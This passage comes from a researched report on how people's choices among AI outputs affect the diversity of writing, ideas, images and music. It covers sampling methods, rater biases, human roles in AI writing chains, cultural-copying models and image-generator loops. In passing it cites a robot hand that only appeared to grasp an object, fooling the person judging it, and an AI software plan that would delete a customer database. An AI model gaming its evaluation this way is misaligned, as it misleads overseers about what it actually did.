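Collecting more of Ana's choices does little to correct the mistake. If one traditional reply appeared in 15 of every 100 sets, she would pick it about 11 times and a secular reply about 89 times. A developer who counted her picks would think she was mostly secular. To learn about her faith, the developer would have to look only at the 15 sets that offered both kinds of reply, because the other 85 offered only secular ones.

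### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang, Milli and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of reply makes similar replies less likely to appear in the same set. A simple way is to have one model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." With this method, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival reply from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction mentioned neither. If 60 percent of sets included a traditional reply, Ana would pick one about 43 times in 100.

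The researchers then tested whether wider sets of candidates help a model learn what a person values. They took requests from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values, and had GPT-4o simulate choosers who always favored one end of a dimension. They trained Llama models on those choices and measured how often the trained model's replies fit the favored value better than the original model's. With ordinary candidates, the result was close to chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from one model, the trained models' replies fit better about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

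The stand-in choosers had fixed values, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidate set. It does not show whether real users would enjoy sets that cover many values. Such a set will usually include more replies that any one person dislikes, so a user whose values match the model's usual replies may have fewer good options than before.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first request in each conversation, three of the four candidates came from negatively correlated sampling and one was an ordinary Llama reply. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study disagreement directly. People also explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the comparisons, so someone like Ana could at least say what was missing.

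### Other ways to widen the candidate set

A similar method works for creative writing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. Poems, stories and jokes written this way were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. The method recovered about two-thirds of the diversity that a model had before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and more capable models benefited more. But quality fell when they asked for too many answers in one request, so they spread large sets over several requests.

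Terwiesch and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on their product ideas. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, working on problems that students identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
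| GPT-4o, revising short drafts to make them more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request for many ideas | 0.679 |
| AI agent that makes existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o with a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

The last row, which uses independent draws, is the closest to ordinary best-of-n and has the lowest diversity. A model that lists many ideas in one session can take its earlier ideas into account. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the products had similar features, especially scents. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, brought GPT-4o's diversity close to the students' level. The researchers measured only the diversity of these wider pools, not whether people would buy the products, so it is unknown whether the added diversity lowered quality.

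In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) also found that AI outputs were less alike when personas were used. They had GPT-4o write 300 adventure story plots as ten different characters. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots that GPT-4 wrote in response to one generic request. People then wrote short stories, some with access to the persona plots and some without AI. By the main measure, the stories in the AI groups were no more alike than those written without AI. An earlier experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which used the generic request, had found that AI plots made people's stories more alike. However, with only 97 stories, Wan and Kalman had about a 55 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they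 observed.

Personas do not always make ideas more varied. In one earlier study of business ideas that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. In one comparison, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560.

The case for mixing models is also weaker than it looks in the table. The pool from four companies scored 0.763, but the most varied of the four models scored 0.756 alone. Pooling mainly protects a user who doesn't know which model is the most varied, since the least varied scored only 0.682.

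Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the diversity of answers from 18 models. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers in a set of 50 and divides the total by the highest possible score. The best single model reached 23.8 percent on a set of real user requests. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models gave no improvement in the final test. A program that predicted the best model for each request reached 26.3 percent, and perfect predictions would have reached 33.0 percent. The program's sets had fewer distinct answers than the best single model's, about 38 instead of 43, but scored higher overall because a reward model rated the answers as better.

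Developers can also generate more candidates, which costs very little, although someone still has to read them. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 away from the nearest GPT-4o idea.

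## How people choose, and what they add by writing or planning

A varied set of outputs helps only if the person choosing can tell which is best. People's choices also depend on how familiar an output sounds and how much work it takes to reject it. People can also do more than choose. In several experiments from 2026, researchers compared collections of works to which people had contributed by commenting, picking, planning or writing.

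### The advantage of familiar outputs

Typicality bias is the tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they have encountered often, and tend to judge a text as truer and better when it is easy to process. In their paper on verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether this bias appears in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

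They used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. From it they formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings. To measure how typical each response was, they calculated its probability per token under two base models, which are language models without any training as assistants. They then fitted the equation

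reward = true quality + α · log(probability of the response) + noise,

where the correctness rating stands for true quality and the helpfulness rating for the reward. If typicality made no difference, α would be close to zero. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, give or take 0.07.

Taken at face value in the Bradley–Terry model, a weight of 0.57 means that a response whose tokens are 2.7 times as probable beats an equally correct one 64 percent of the time. Two fluent responses probably differ by much less. If the tokens of one are 20 percent more probable, it wins about 53 percent of the time. Typicality therefore matters most when people choose among outputs of similar quality, as is common with jokes, stories and pictures.

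The estimate may overstate raters' bias toward typical responses. If one of two equally correct responses is clearer, it is probably also more typical, and a rater who prefers it isn't making a mistake. Training on such ratings can pass the bias on to a model, although *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can leave a model either more or less varied than the data it learns from.

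### Position, length and effort

The French government runs a public site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote on them. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, lists things that may sway a vote, including an answer's length, tone, formatting and opening words, and how quickly it arrives. The paper doesn't measure how much each one matters.

A response's position may matter less. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses and found no tendency to favor the first or the second. Rereading was more common among people who agreed about which response was better. People who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two, which their final choices alone don't show and which the paper interprets as indecision.

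People also sometimes change their choices when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, whereas random choices would match half the time. Someone who picked their real favorite 80 percent of the time would also match 68 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on cases where a participant had called one answer "much better".

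Effort may also influence choices. Survey respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. On that basis, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) predicts that people will correct fewer of an AI system's suggestions when a correction takes extra work. If the same is true when people choose among several outputs, some users pick one only because they don't want to write another request. Accepting an image from a grid of four takes one click, while rejecting all four means describing what is wrong. Fatigue would presumably make users settle more often.

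### Answers the chooser can't check

These influences are most dangerous when the chooser can't tell whether an answer is correct. Someone comparing two explanations of a tax rule may have little besides the wording to judge them by. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to take fluent text as true and to be less critical of information that fits their existing beliefs, so both tendencies will probably affect such choices.

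The equation for typicality gives a rough estimate of the risk. If the chooser can't judge correctness at all, only typicality influences the choice, and a wrong answer would beat a right one 64 percent of the time if its tokens were 2.7 times as probable. Most choosers know something about the subject and will do better. HelpSteer can't show how much better, because the researchers compared only answers with the same correctness rating.

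The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a real example of this problem. The person judging it needed a way to check depth, and more clips to choose from would not have helped.

### Picking the most creative idea

Psychologists studied how people select ideas long before generative AI, mainly to find out whether brainstorming works. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) reports eight experiments on idea selection. People who generated more ideas did not select better ones. Exploring a topic in depth made the ideas people generated more original, but not the ones they selected. People kept choosing ideas that seemed feasible and desirable, which got in the way of choosing creative ones.

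A later experiment tested whether people choose badly because they are judging their own work. In *Creativity*, a paper on selecting one's own and other people's ideas, participants each proposed six solutions to a social problem. The participant and another person then each picked the solution they considered most creative. Their picks were equally creative, but no more creative than the average of the six.

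Terwiesch and colleagues note that the best idea in a pool tends to be better when the pool is larger, has a higher average quality and varies more in quality. But someone still has to identify the best idea, and their judgment may be imperfect. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and let ρ be the correlation between a chooser's judgments and true quality. If the best of n ideas is on average m standard deviations above the mean, the chosen idea is on average ρ · m standard deviations above it. The table shows this gain for different choosers.

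| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 2.34 |

A mediocre judge choosing from 16 candidates does about as well as a better judge choosing from four. When people's picks are no better than average, as in *Creativity*, ρ is close to zero and extra candidates don't help them find creative ideas.

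However, people who fail to pick the most creative idea may still be picking the one they want. In related studies, Rietzschel and colleagues told some participants to select creative or original ideas. These participants chose more original ideas but were less satisfied with their choices, and the ideas were rated less effective. People's usual choices thus seem to reflect a preference for ideas that work. Choosing this way gives people a kind of control, even if they pass over the more unusual ideas.

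Thinking harder doesn't necessarily improve selection. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this* describes two experiments in which some participants chose intuitively and others deliberately. Only the intuitive choosers selected ideas more creative than the pool's average, but their selections were no more useful than the deliberate choosers'.

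People also don't adopt every idea an AI model gives them. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants who saw seven AI ideas in each round submitted just over five ideas on average. The paper suggests that they may have had trouble judging the AI ideas or preferred to come up with their own.

### Liking a picture and building on it

People do not always build on the pictures they praise. On the website Artbreeder, users make pictures with an AI generator by combining existing pictures and text requests. The site holds daily "remix parties", which start from a single picture. Users can remix that picture or any later entry, and like one another's work.

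In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) analyzed 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. They trained a statistical model on half the parties and used it to estimate how improbable each image in the other half was. The more improbable an image, the more novel they considered it. This measure doesn't distinguish inventive images from incoherent ones.

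More novel parent images led to more novel offspring. An increase of one standard deviation in the parents' novelty went with an increase of 0.46 in the offspring's. For each standard deviation of novelty, offspring received about 4 percent more likes, but users were about 1 percent less inclined to remix them. Complexity discouraged remixing more, by about 7 percent. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that simple pictures are easier to modify, and compare them to the drum breaks that hip-hop producers often sample.

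The evidence for the remixing preference is weak. The statistical model explains only 9 percent of the variation in how often users remixed an image, compared with 43 percent for likes. Users were also asked, under the party rules, to keep some aspect of the original, which may have discouraged them from remixing the strangest pictures. But the results show that likes can predict poorly what people will reuse.

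Besides choosing among images, users also contributed to novelty through the text they wrote. An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty of the text request went with an increase of 0.25 in the novelty of the image, a little over half the effect of the parent images.

Youngblood and colleagues also report that pictures became less novel, less complex and more alike as the parties went on, often ending up as steampunk scenes or alien architecture, but their estimates only partly support this. Novelty and complexity fell very slightly over time, but images further down a chain of remixes were not reliably less novel and were slightly more complex. The common themes come from visual inspection of the images.

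### One person in a chain of AI writers

Remixing combines selection with new work, so studies of remixing can't show which one adds variety. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the writing of each story into six stages: a plan, a first draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. A different person or a fresh AI agent handled each stage and saw the previous stage's output and the original writing prompt.

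People did everything in some chains, and AI agents did everything in others. In the remaining four conditions, people filled only one role. The researchers used four writing prompts and aimed for six chains per prompt in every condition. They removed stories they suspected of containing outside text or AI help, which left 427 story versions from 333 participants. Another 227 people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. The researchers measured diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to the other stories written from the same prompt under the same condition.

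All-AI stories were rated more creative than all-human ones, 5.10 compared with 4.35, but they were much less diverse. In one set of all-AI chains, two separate stories each had a researcher who treated a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. According to an AI model's labels of every change, people more often dropped parts of the plot or turned them into something else, while AI agents mostly reworded and elaborated what was already there.

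The table shows how diversity depended on the human role.

| Human role | Human turns per chain | Change from draft to final story | Final diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every role | 6 | −0.11 | Highest |
| Revising | 2 | +0.23 | 0.401 |
| Planning | 1 | −0.04 | 0.358 |
| Writing | 1 | −0.08 | 0.278 |
| Reviewing | 2 | Slight rise | 0.214 |
| None | 0 | +0.02 | Statistically the same as reviewing |

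One sentence in the paper prints "Review" where the 0.401 belongs to "Revise", as the rest of the results make clear.

Human plans and human drafts led to about equally diverse first drafts, but the plans had a more lasting effect. AI agents kept most of a plan's content while rewriting the words, whereas later AI revisions removed much of what human writers had added. The writers had also worked from an AI plan. Human revisers changed the stories most, but they had two turns and no AI agent revised the stories after them. Their lead over planners therefore doesn't prove that revision is the better use of a person's time, and it was not statistically significant.

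Average creativity ratings ranged from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers, but the differences among the four single-role conditions were not statistically significant. People enjoyed reviewing less than writing.

The reviewers wrote comments rather than picking among candidates, so their poor result doesn't directly measure the effect of choosing. An AI reviser could ignore a comment, and Li and colleagues report that revisers seldom made much use of the advice. A pick always takes effect, so a person who picked one of four AI drafts would have more power than these reviewers over which draft survived. But they would have less opportunity to contribute an idea, because they couldn't ask for a different ending.

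The AI agents all used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by late 2026. Increasing the randomness of sampling and assigning random personas each made the AI stories more diverse, but still less diverse than the human ones. The stories were at most a few hundred words long, and neither the writers nor the raters were professionals. A novelist who reviews a long manuscript might have far more influence.

### Picking ready-made metaphors

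An experiment with metaphors comes closer to testing choice. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to complete the sentence "It feels like ____. This is because ____" for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class. About half were native English speakers.

One group worked without AI. A second saw five AI-written metaphors with explanations before writing, and could adopt, adapt or ignore them, or ask for new ones. A third wrote their own metaphor first, then saw five AI-written explanations for it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

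| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Complete metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that AI-suggested metaphors made people's answers more alike. AI help with the explanations did not significantly change the diversity of the metaphors, which people in that group had thought of themselves. But when each metaphor was measured together with its explanation, responses from both AI groups were less diverse than those from the group without AI. The loss of variety appeared in whichever part of the text people could take from a list of AI suggestions.

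Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more diverse than native speakers'. When both groups saw AI metaphors, the difference was no longer detectable. But a direct test of whether AI metaphors had reduced the difference found no significant effect, so the evidence for a reduction is weak. Among people who had AI help, the most diverse metaphors came from non-native speakers who worked in their own language and let the AI translate. They chose this option themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

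Individual writers still had good reason to use the AI metaphors. Another 351 people, who didn't know about the AI help, rated the results on 100-point scales. AI metaphors raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by almost 5 points, and raised scores for fit and explanation by 3 to 4 points for both groups of writers. Novelty rose more among the weakest metaphors than among the best.

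Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with AI personas given the participants' backgrounds. Personas had greatly widened the range of GPT-4o's product ideas, but here their metaphors were less diverse than those of every human group, including the people who saw AI metaphors. The best of three models reached about 75 percent of the diversity of people writing without AI. Raising the models' randomness narrowed the gap but never closed it, and at one model's most random setting, about one word in seven was gibberish.

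### When more people use the same model

How much variety a society loses also depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, using two kinds of task. In one, people proposed a hypothesis, for example about why stars might be disappearing one by one. In the other, they wrote a three-to-five-sentence story around three given words.

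The researchers compared 11 settings, which ranged from a person thinking of the ideas, drafting the answer and finishing it to a person copying a finished AI answer. In between, people edited an AI draft, gave their own draft to the AI to finish, had the AI write from their ideas, or wrote from the AI's ideas. Each setting with AI had two versions, one with a single model and one with a mixture of models and personas.

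Their formula for collective diversity follows from drawing two works at random. If a share x of people use AI, both works come from non-users with probability (1 − x)², both come from users with probability x², and one comes from each group with probability 2x(1 − x). Collective diversity is therefore

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D(human) + x² · D(AI) + 2x(1 − x) · D(between),

where D(human) is the average difference between two works made without AI, D(AI) is the average difference between two works made with it, and D(between) is the average difference between one of each.

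Suppose two answers copied from an AI differ by 0.33, while two human answers, or a human answer and an AI answer, differ by 1. Diversity falls from 1 to 0.83 when half the population copies from the AI, then to 0.33 when everyone does. The first users reduce diversity only slightly because most other works are still human. Under the formula, diversity can also peak when only some people use AI, if AI works differ more from human works than human works do from each other. Nguyen and colleagues found several such peaks with mixed models.

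The formula assumes that the works from each group stay the same as x changes. To test this, the researchers let some participants decide whether to use AI. When participants could copy a finished answer, half chose to use AI. Diversity was 0.84 times the human-only level, close to the 0.83 the researchers got by mixing answers from separate groups. Average quality was 24 percent higher than without AI, and people spent 40 percent less time on average. Those benefits help explain why people would copy even if it makes everyone's work more alike.

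In a smaller test, three people sorted sets of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same idea. Their judgments closely matched the automated measure of diversity.

| How people produced the hypotheses | Distinct ideas per 20 answers | Diversity compared with human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote without AI | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Wrote from one model's ideas | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| Wrote from mixed models' ideas | 8.5 | 1.05 |
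| Copied from mixed models | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| Copied from one model | 1.8 | 0.33 |

Mixing models and personas increased the diversity of answers most when people contributed little to them. In the main study, it raised the diversity of copied answers by 0.44 for hypotheses and 0.46 for stories, on a scale where human-only diversity is 1. More than half of that gain came from the personas. When people wrote the final answer themselves using AI ideas, mixing changed diversity by only −0.02 for hypotheses and 0.08 for stories.

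Finer interaction also helped keep work varied. When everyone used the same model, people who wrote their own text from AI ideas and could ask for new ideas produced more varied hypotheses than people working alone. Their stories were only slightly less varied. Works were less varied when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, even though people could revise their ideas and ask for another draft.

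That result seems to conflict with the metaphor experiment, in which AI ideas reduced diversity. The results probably differ because the AI's ideas were more finished in one experiment than in the other. Nguyen and colleagues had the AI suggest phrases of three to five words, which people had to turn into a hypothesis or story. Dong and Yakura supplied complete metaphors that people could submit unchanged. AI suggestions may therefore reduce diversity only a little if they leave most of the work to the person. This explanation is tentative because no experiment here directly varied the length of the suggestions.

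### What evaluation adds compared with origination

Evaluating outputs is most valuable when some are much worse than others and the person choosing can tell, as with the software plan that would delete a customer database. When several outputs are good, evaluating them adds less, and a person with an unusual idea can add something that none of them contains.

Li and colleagues calculated which human role was best as the weight given to diversity rather than creativity changed. Reviewing was best when diversity got less than about 20 percent of the weight, planning between 20 and 50 percent, and revising above 50 percent. The exact boundaries are uncertain because the differences in creativity were small and noisy, but the results show why a software company and a literary magazine might want people in different roles.

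Choosing can still make a collection more varied than the generator's own output if people have different tastes. If a generator draws cats in four styles, one 70 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, two random pictures differ in style 48 percent of the time. Suppose each person sees a grid of four pictures and picks one in their favorite style, or a random one if that style is missing. If people's favorites are evenly split among the four styles, two people's picks differ in style 56 percent of the time. If everyone prefers the common style, their picks differ only about 2 percent of the time.

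With evenly split tastes, the figure would rise to 75 percent if people could name the style they wanted or draw it themselves. In that case, choosing from the grid recovers less than a third of the variety lost to the generator's bias toward certain styles. The loss falls mostly on people who like rare styles, since each has only a 34 percent chance of seeing their favorite in the grid.

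## How chosen versions spread from person to person

Choices can shape a culture even if no developer trains a model on them. Someone posts the picture they picked from a grid, other people see it, and some of them ask a generator for something similar. Researchers have modeled this kind of copying since the late twentieth century to explain how songs, tools and words change. Their models track which versions people copy and how much a version changes with each copy.

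### Variety under random copying

In the simplest model, unbiased copying, people have no preferences. In each round, each of N people copies a random person from the previous round or, with probability μ, invents something new. Variety shrinks even without preferences, because some versions happen not to be copied and disappear, and only new inventions can replace them.

A short calculation shows how much variety survives. Let F be the chance that two people have the same version. For them to match, neither can have just invented something, which has probability (1 − μ)². They must also have copied either the same person, with probability 1/N, or two different people who already matched:

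F = (1 − μ)² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · F].

When μ is small, F settles close to

F = 1/(1 + 2Nμ).

The inverse, 1 + 2Nμ, is the effective number of versions, meaning how many equally common versions would give the same chance of a match. In a population of 1,000, it is about 21 if one person in 100 invents something each round, and 3 if one person in 1,000 does. The actual number of versions is higher in both cases because a few people always have rare ones.

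AI lowers the invention rate μ when people who would have invented something pick a familiar candidate instead, and raises it when it helps someone make something that nobody would have made otherwise. AI may also raise N, the number of creators. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) notes that more capable tools bring more people into creative work. The formula depends only on the product of N and μ, so doubling the number of creators could offset each one inventing half as often.

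An idea counts toward μ only if nobody else has it. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique when people worked without help, but 94 percent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", so together they added only one name to the group's total.

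A shared favorite like this can reduce variety even if people invent as much as before. Suppose in each round one person in 100 still invents something, one takes the generator's favorite idea, and the rest copy others at random. In the long run, the favorite's average share is the rate at which people take it from the generator divided by the sum of that rate and the invention rate μ, which here gives one half. Two people chosen at random then have the same version at least a quarter of the time, and the effective number of versions drops from 21 to less than 4. The example assumes that the generator's favorite never changes and that nobody avoids it for being common.

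### Biased copying

People don't usually copy at random. Transmission biases are tendencies in social learning that make people favor some versions over others. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* describes several, including conformity and novelty biases, in which a version's popularity disproportionately affects whether people adopt it. The examples in the table are invented, and those with 1,000 people use a μ of 0.01.

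| Kind of copying | What people favor | Example | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Nothing in particular | 1,000 people keep about 21 effective versions | Slow loss, which invention offsets |
| Conformist | Common versions | Everyone copies the majority among three random people, and a version's share grows from 60 to 97 percent in five rounds | Fast loss |
| Novelty | Rare versions | Everyone copies the odd one out among three random people, and a version's share falls from 60 to 50 percent in one round | Protects rare versions |
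| Content | Versions with appealing qualities | A version that is 10 percent more attractive than its rivals grows from 1 percent to half the population in about 48 rounds | Loss if tastes agree, less if they differ |
| Prestige | Versions that admired people use | People copy only 50 of the 1,000, which leaves about 2 effective versions | Loss, because few people serve as models |

Typicality bias, the preference for familiar outputs, is a content bias, but it works much like conformity because wording usually feels familiar when many people already use it. A popular generator resembles an extreme case of prestige bias, in which a whole population learns from one source.

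Researchers often infer these biases from large records of what people adopted. Archaeologists studying ceramics pioneered this method, and others later applied it to dog breeds, cooking ingredients and baby names. The results differ even within music. The paper on sampling cites some evidence of novelty bias for dissonant intervals in Western classical music, and of conformity bias for rhythms in enka, a Japanese genre. These results suggest that people do not always copy what is common.

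### Choice and rewriting in one equation

All these biases concern which version people copy. Versions also change during copying, and a generator that produces "something similar" changes them a great deal. The Price equation separates the two effects. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, writes it for culture as

w̄ · Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz).

Here z is any measurable trait, such as how unpredictable a song is, and w is the number of later versions that a version influences. The left side is the change in the average trait multiplied by the average of w. The covariance is positive if versions with more of the trait are copied more, and negative if they are copied less. The last term is the average difference between copies and their originals, weighted toward originals with many copies.

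When people pick among outputs and a generator makes new versions of the ones they picked, the covariance mostly reflects human choice and the last term mostly reflects the generator's rewriting. The equation is true by definition and can't predict either one, but Nettle values it because it shows where a change came from.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before. In one version, learners preferred simple songs and copied them accurately. In another, they picked teachers at random but made the songs slightly more regular. In a third, they preferred complicated songs but forgot some of the surprising parts. The songs became simpler at almost the same rate in all three. So if AI-made culture becomes bland, that doesn't necessarily mean people chose bland outputs, since they may have picked the most unusual candidate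 every time.

Suppose that users like a style that departs from the generator's norm, and that each round of choosing moves the average picture 2 points further from that norm. When the generator then makes new versions, it removes 10 percent of the distance. The style is 1.8 points from the norm after one round and 3.4 after two. It settles at 18 points, where choosing adds 2 points per round and the generator removes 2. If the generator removes 50 percent of the distance each round, the style settles at 2 points.

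If each round of choosing shifts a style by s points and rewriting then removes a share r of the total shift, the shift settles at s · (1 − r)/r. Doubling s doubles the final shift, but lowering r from 50 to 10 percent multiplies it by nine. Even a perfect judge gains only about 70 percent more by choosing from 16 candidates instead of four. People who want to change a style may therefore get more control from a generator that preserves what they picked than from having more candidates.

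Nettle also warns that much of culture doesn't fit the equation. When two colleagues revise a theory together by email, each influences the other, so neither is simply the ancestor or the descendant. The same problem arises when a user revises a draft with a chatbot over ten turns, so the equation fits that kind of conversation less well than it fits a choice from a grid of finished pictures.

### Music shaped only by ratings

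In DarwinTunes, an online experiment that Bob MacCallum, Armand Leroi and colleagues published in 2012, listeners' ratings alone decided how computer-made music developed. The experiment began with short loops of sound that a program had generated randomly. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* explains that listeners rated loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". No composer took part, and listeners couldn't make requests.

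Whenever listeners had rated 20 loops, the program dropped the bottom 10 and paired the top 10 at random. It mixed the code of each pair, added random mutations, and replaced the parents with the results, which kept the population at 100 loops. MacCallum told Inside Science that 6,931 listeners made 85,533 ratings over 2,513 generations, and that the program created 50,480 loops. That is fewer than two ratings per loop. Keeping the better half of 20 loops is also only about one bit of selection, roughly the same as picking the best of four pictures.

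These weak choices added up. Listeners later rated loops from different generations side by side, and their ratings showed that appeal had risen quickly for about 600 generations. The random sounds had turned into what Leroi described as a kind of electronic dance music. In Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, MacCallum says the team already knew the program could make good music for a single user and had wanted to find out whether it could do so with hundreds of listeners.

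After about 600 generations, the loops' appeal stopped rising, as did two traits that went with it, the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythm. The researchers estimated which combination of the two traits would appeal most and found that the loops had not reached it. They concluded that the offspring probably differed too much from their parents. Mixing two loops could separate parts that worked well together, and a small mutation could spoil a delicate pattern. In terms of the Price equation, listeners' choices increased appeal while inaccurate copying reduced it, until the two effects balanced.

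DarwinTunes is the strongest demonstration that selection can create something new, since no one had planned the music. But Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, argue that it is weaker evidence about real culture, because its design assumed that changes between generations are rare and random. People often change what they copy, and in consistent directions. In experiments by Kirby and colleagues, each participant learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones without any selection. Nettle cites a similar experiment with rhythms. Musical structure can therefore arise from selection or from biased copying, and finding it in existing music doesn't show which was responsible.

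The criticism applies to today's generators too, because their changes aren't random either. When a generator pulls every new version toward its typical output, choosers have more to work against than they did in DarwinTunes. Such a generator also seldom produces noise, so choosers don't need hundreds of rounds to get something listenable. Choosers today may therefore get something they like sooner than they did in DarwinTunes, but may not be able to move a style as far from its starting point.

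DarwinTunes also combined all listeners' ratings to evolve a single population of loops. Leroi suspected that the site attracted fans of electronic music. Sinclair, Ursell and colleagues (2022), in *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, question whether anyone can measure improvement in art this way, since the same death metal track can be intensely satisfying to one listener and torture to another. A listener who disliked dance music would have had little influence on the loops and little reason to think they had improved.

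### Image loops without a chooser

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) tested what happens when nobody chooses. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a text, the model LLaVA described the picture, and the generator made the next picture from that description. Every picture had exactly one successor, so the covariance in the Price equation was zero and any consistent change came from rewriting.

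The researchers used a search program to find 100 very different starting texts. They ran each one for 100 steps at seven levels of randomness, making 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a crisis. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room with red decoration. The descriptions drifted far from the starting texts at every level of randomness, and the changes from one step to the next leveled off after about 20 steps.

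Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, and called the results "visual elevator music". They found similar convergence in 16 pairings of four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model explained about 14 percent of the variation in how much the content changed per step, compared with 0.2 percent for the generator. Much of the detail may be lost when the models describe the images.

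The figure of 12 is approximate because it comes from a statistical method for grouping similar texts, and some of the groups are broad, such as "sports and action imagery". The same method produced 15 to 20 groups at most individual levels of randomness, although the whole pool can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. The pictures clearly became more generic, but the study doesn't establish that only a dozen kinds remain.

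The endpoints are not completely fixed either. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in loops of up to 1,000 steps, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly to a different generic motif after several hundred steps. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that in another loop, successive pictures were quite similar from the second step on, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.75. This shows that such loops settle quickly, but not that different loops end in the same place.

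Hintze told Scimex that the cause was largely the training data, because what millions of images have in common is what people take pictures of. In the paper, Hintze and colleagues put more weight on the design of the models. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also had no comparison group of people describing and redrawing pictures, although the paper cites older research in which people reproduced stories and images from memory and their versions drifted toward what they expected.

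In *'Visual elevator music'*, the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal (2026) argues that generators still pull results toward the average when people write the requests, select outputs or refine them. The experiment didn't test this opinion, since its loops never included a person. The example with 18 and 2 points suggests that he is right about the pull but that its effect could vary widely. If rewriting removes a small share of what people chose, the style can stay far from the norm indefinitely.

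### People and machines in the same network

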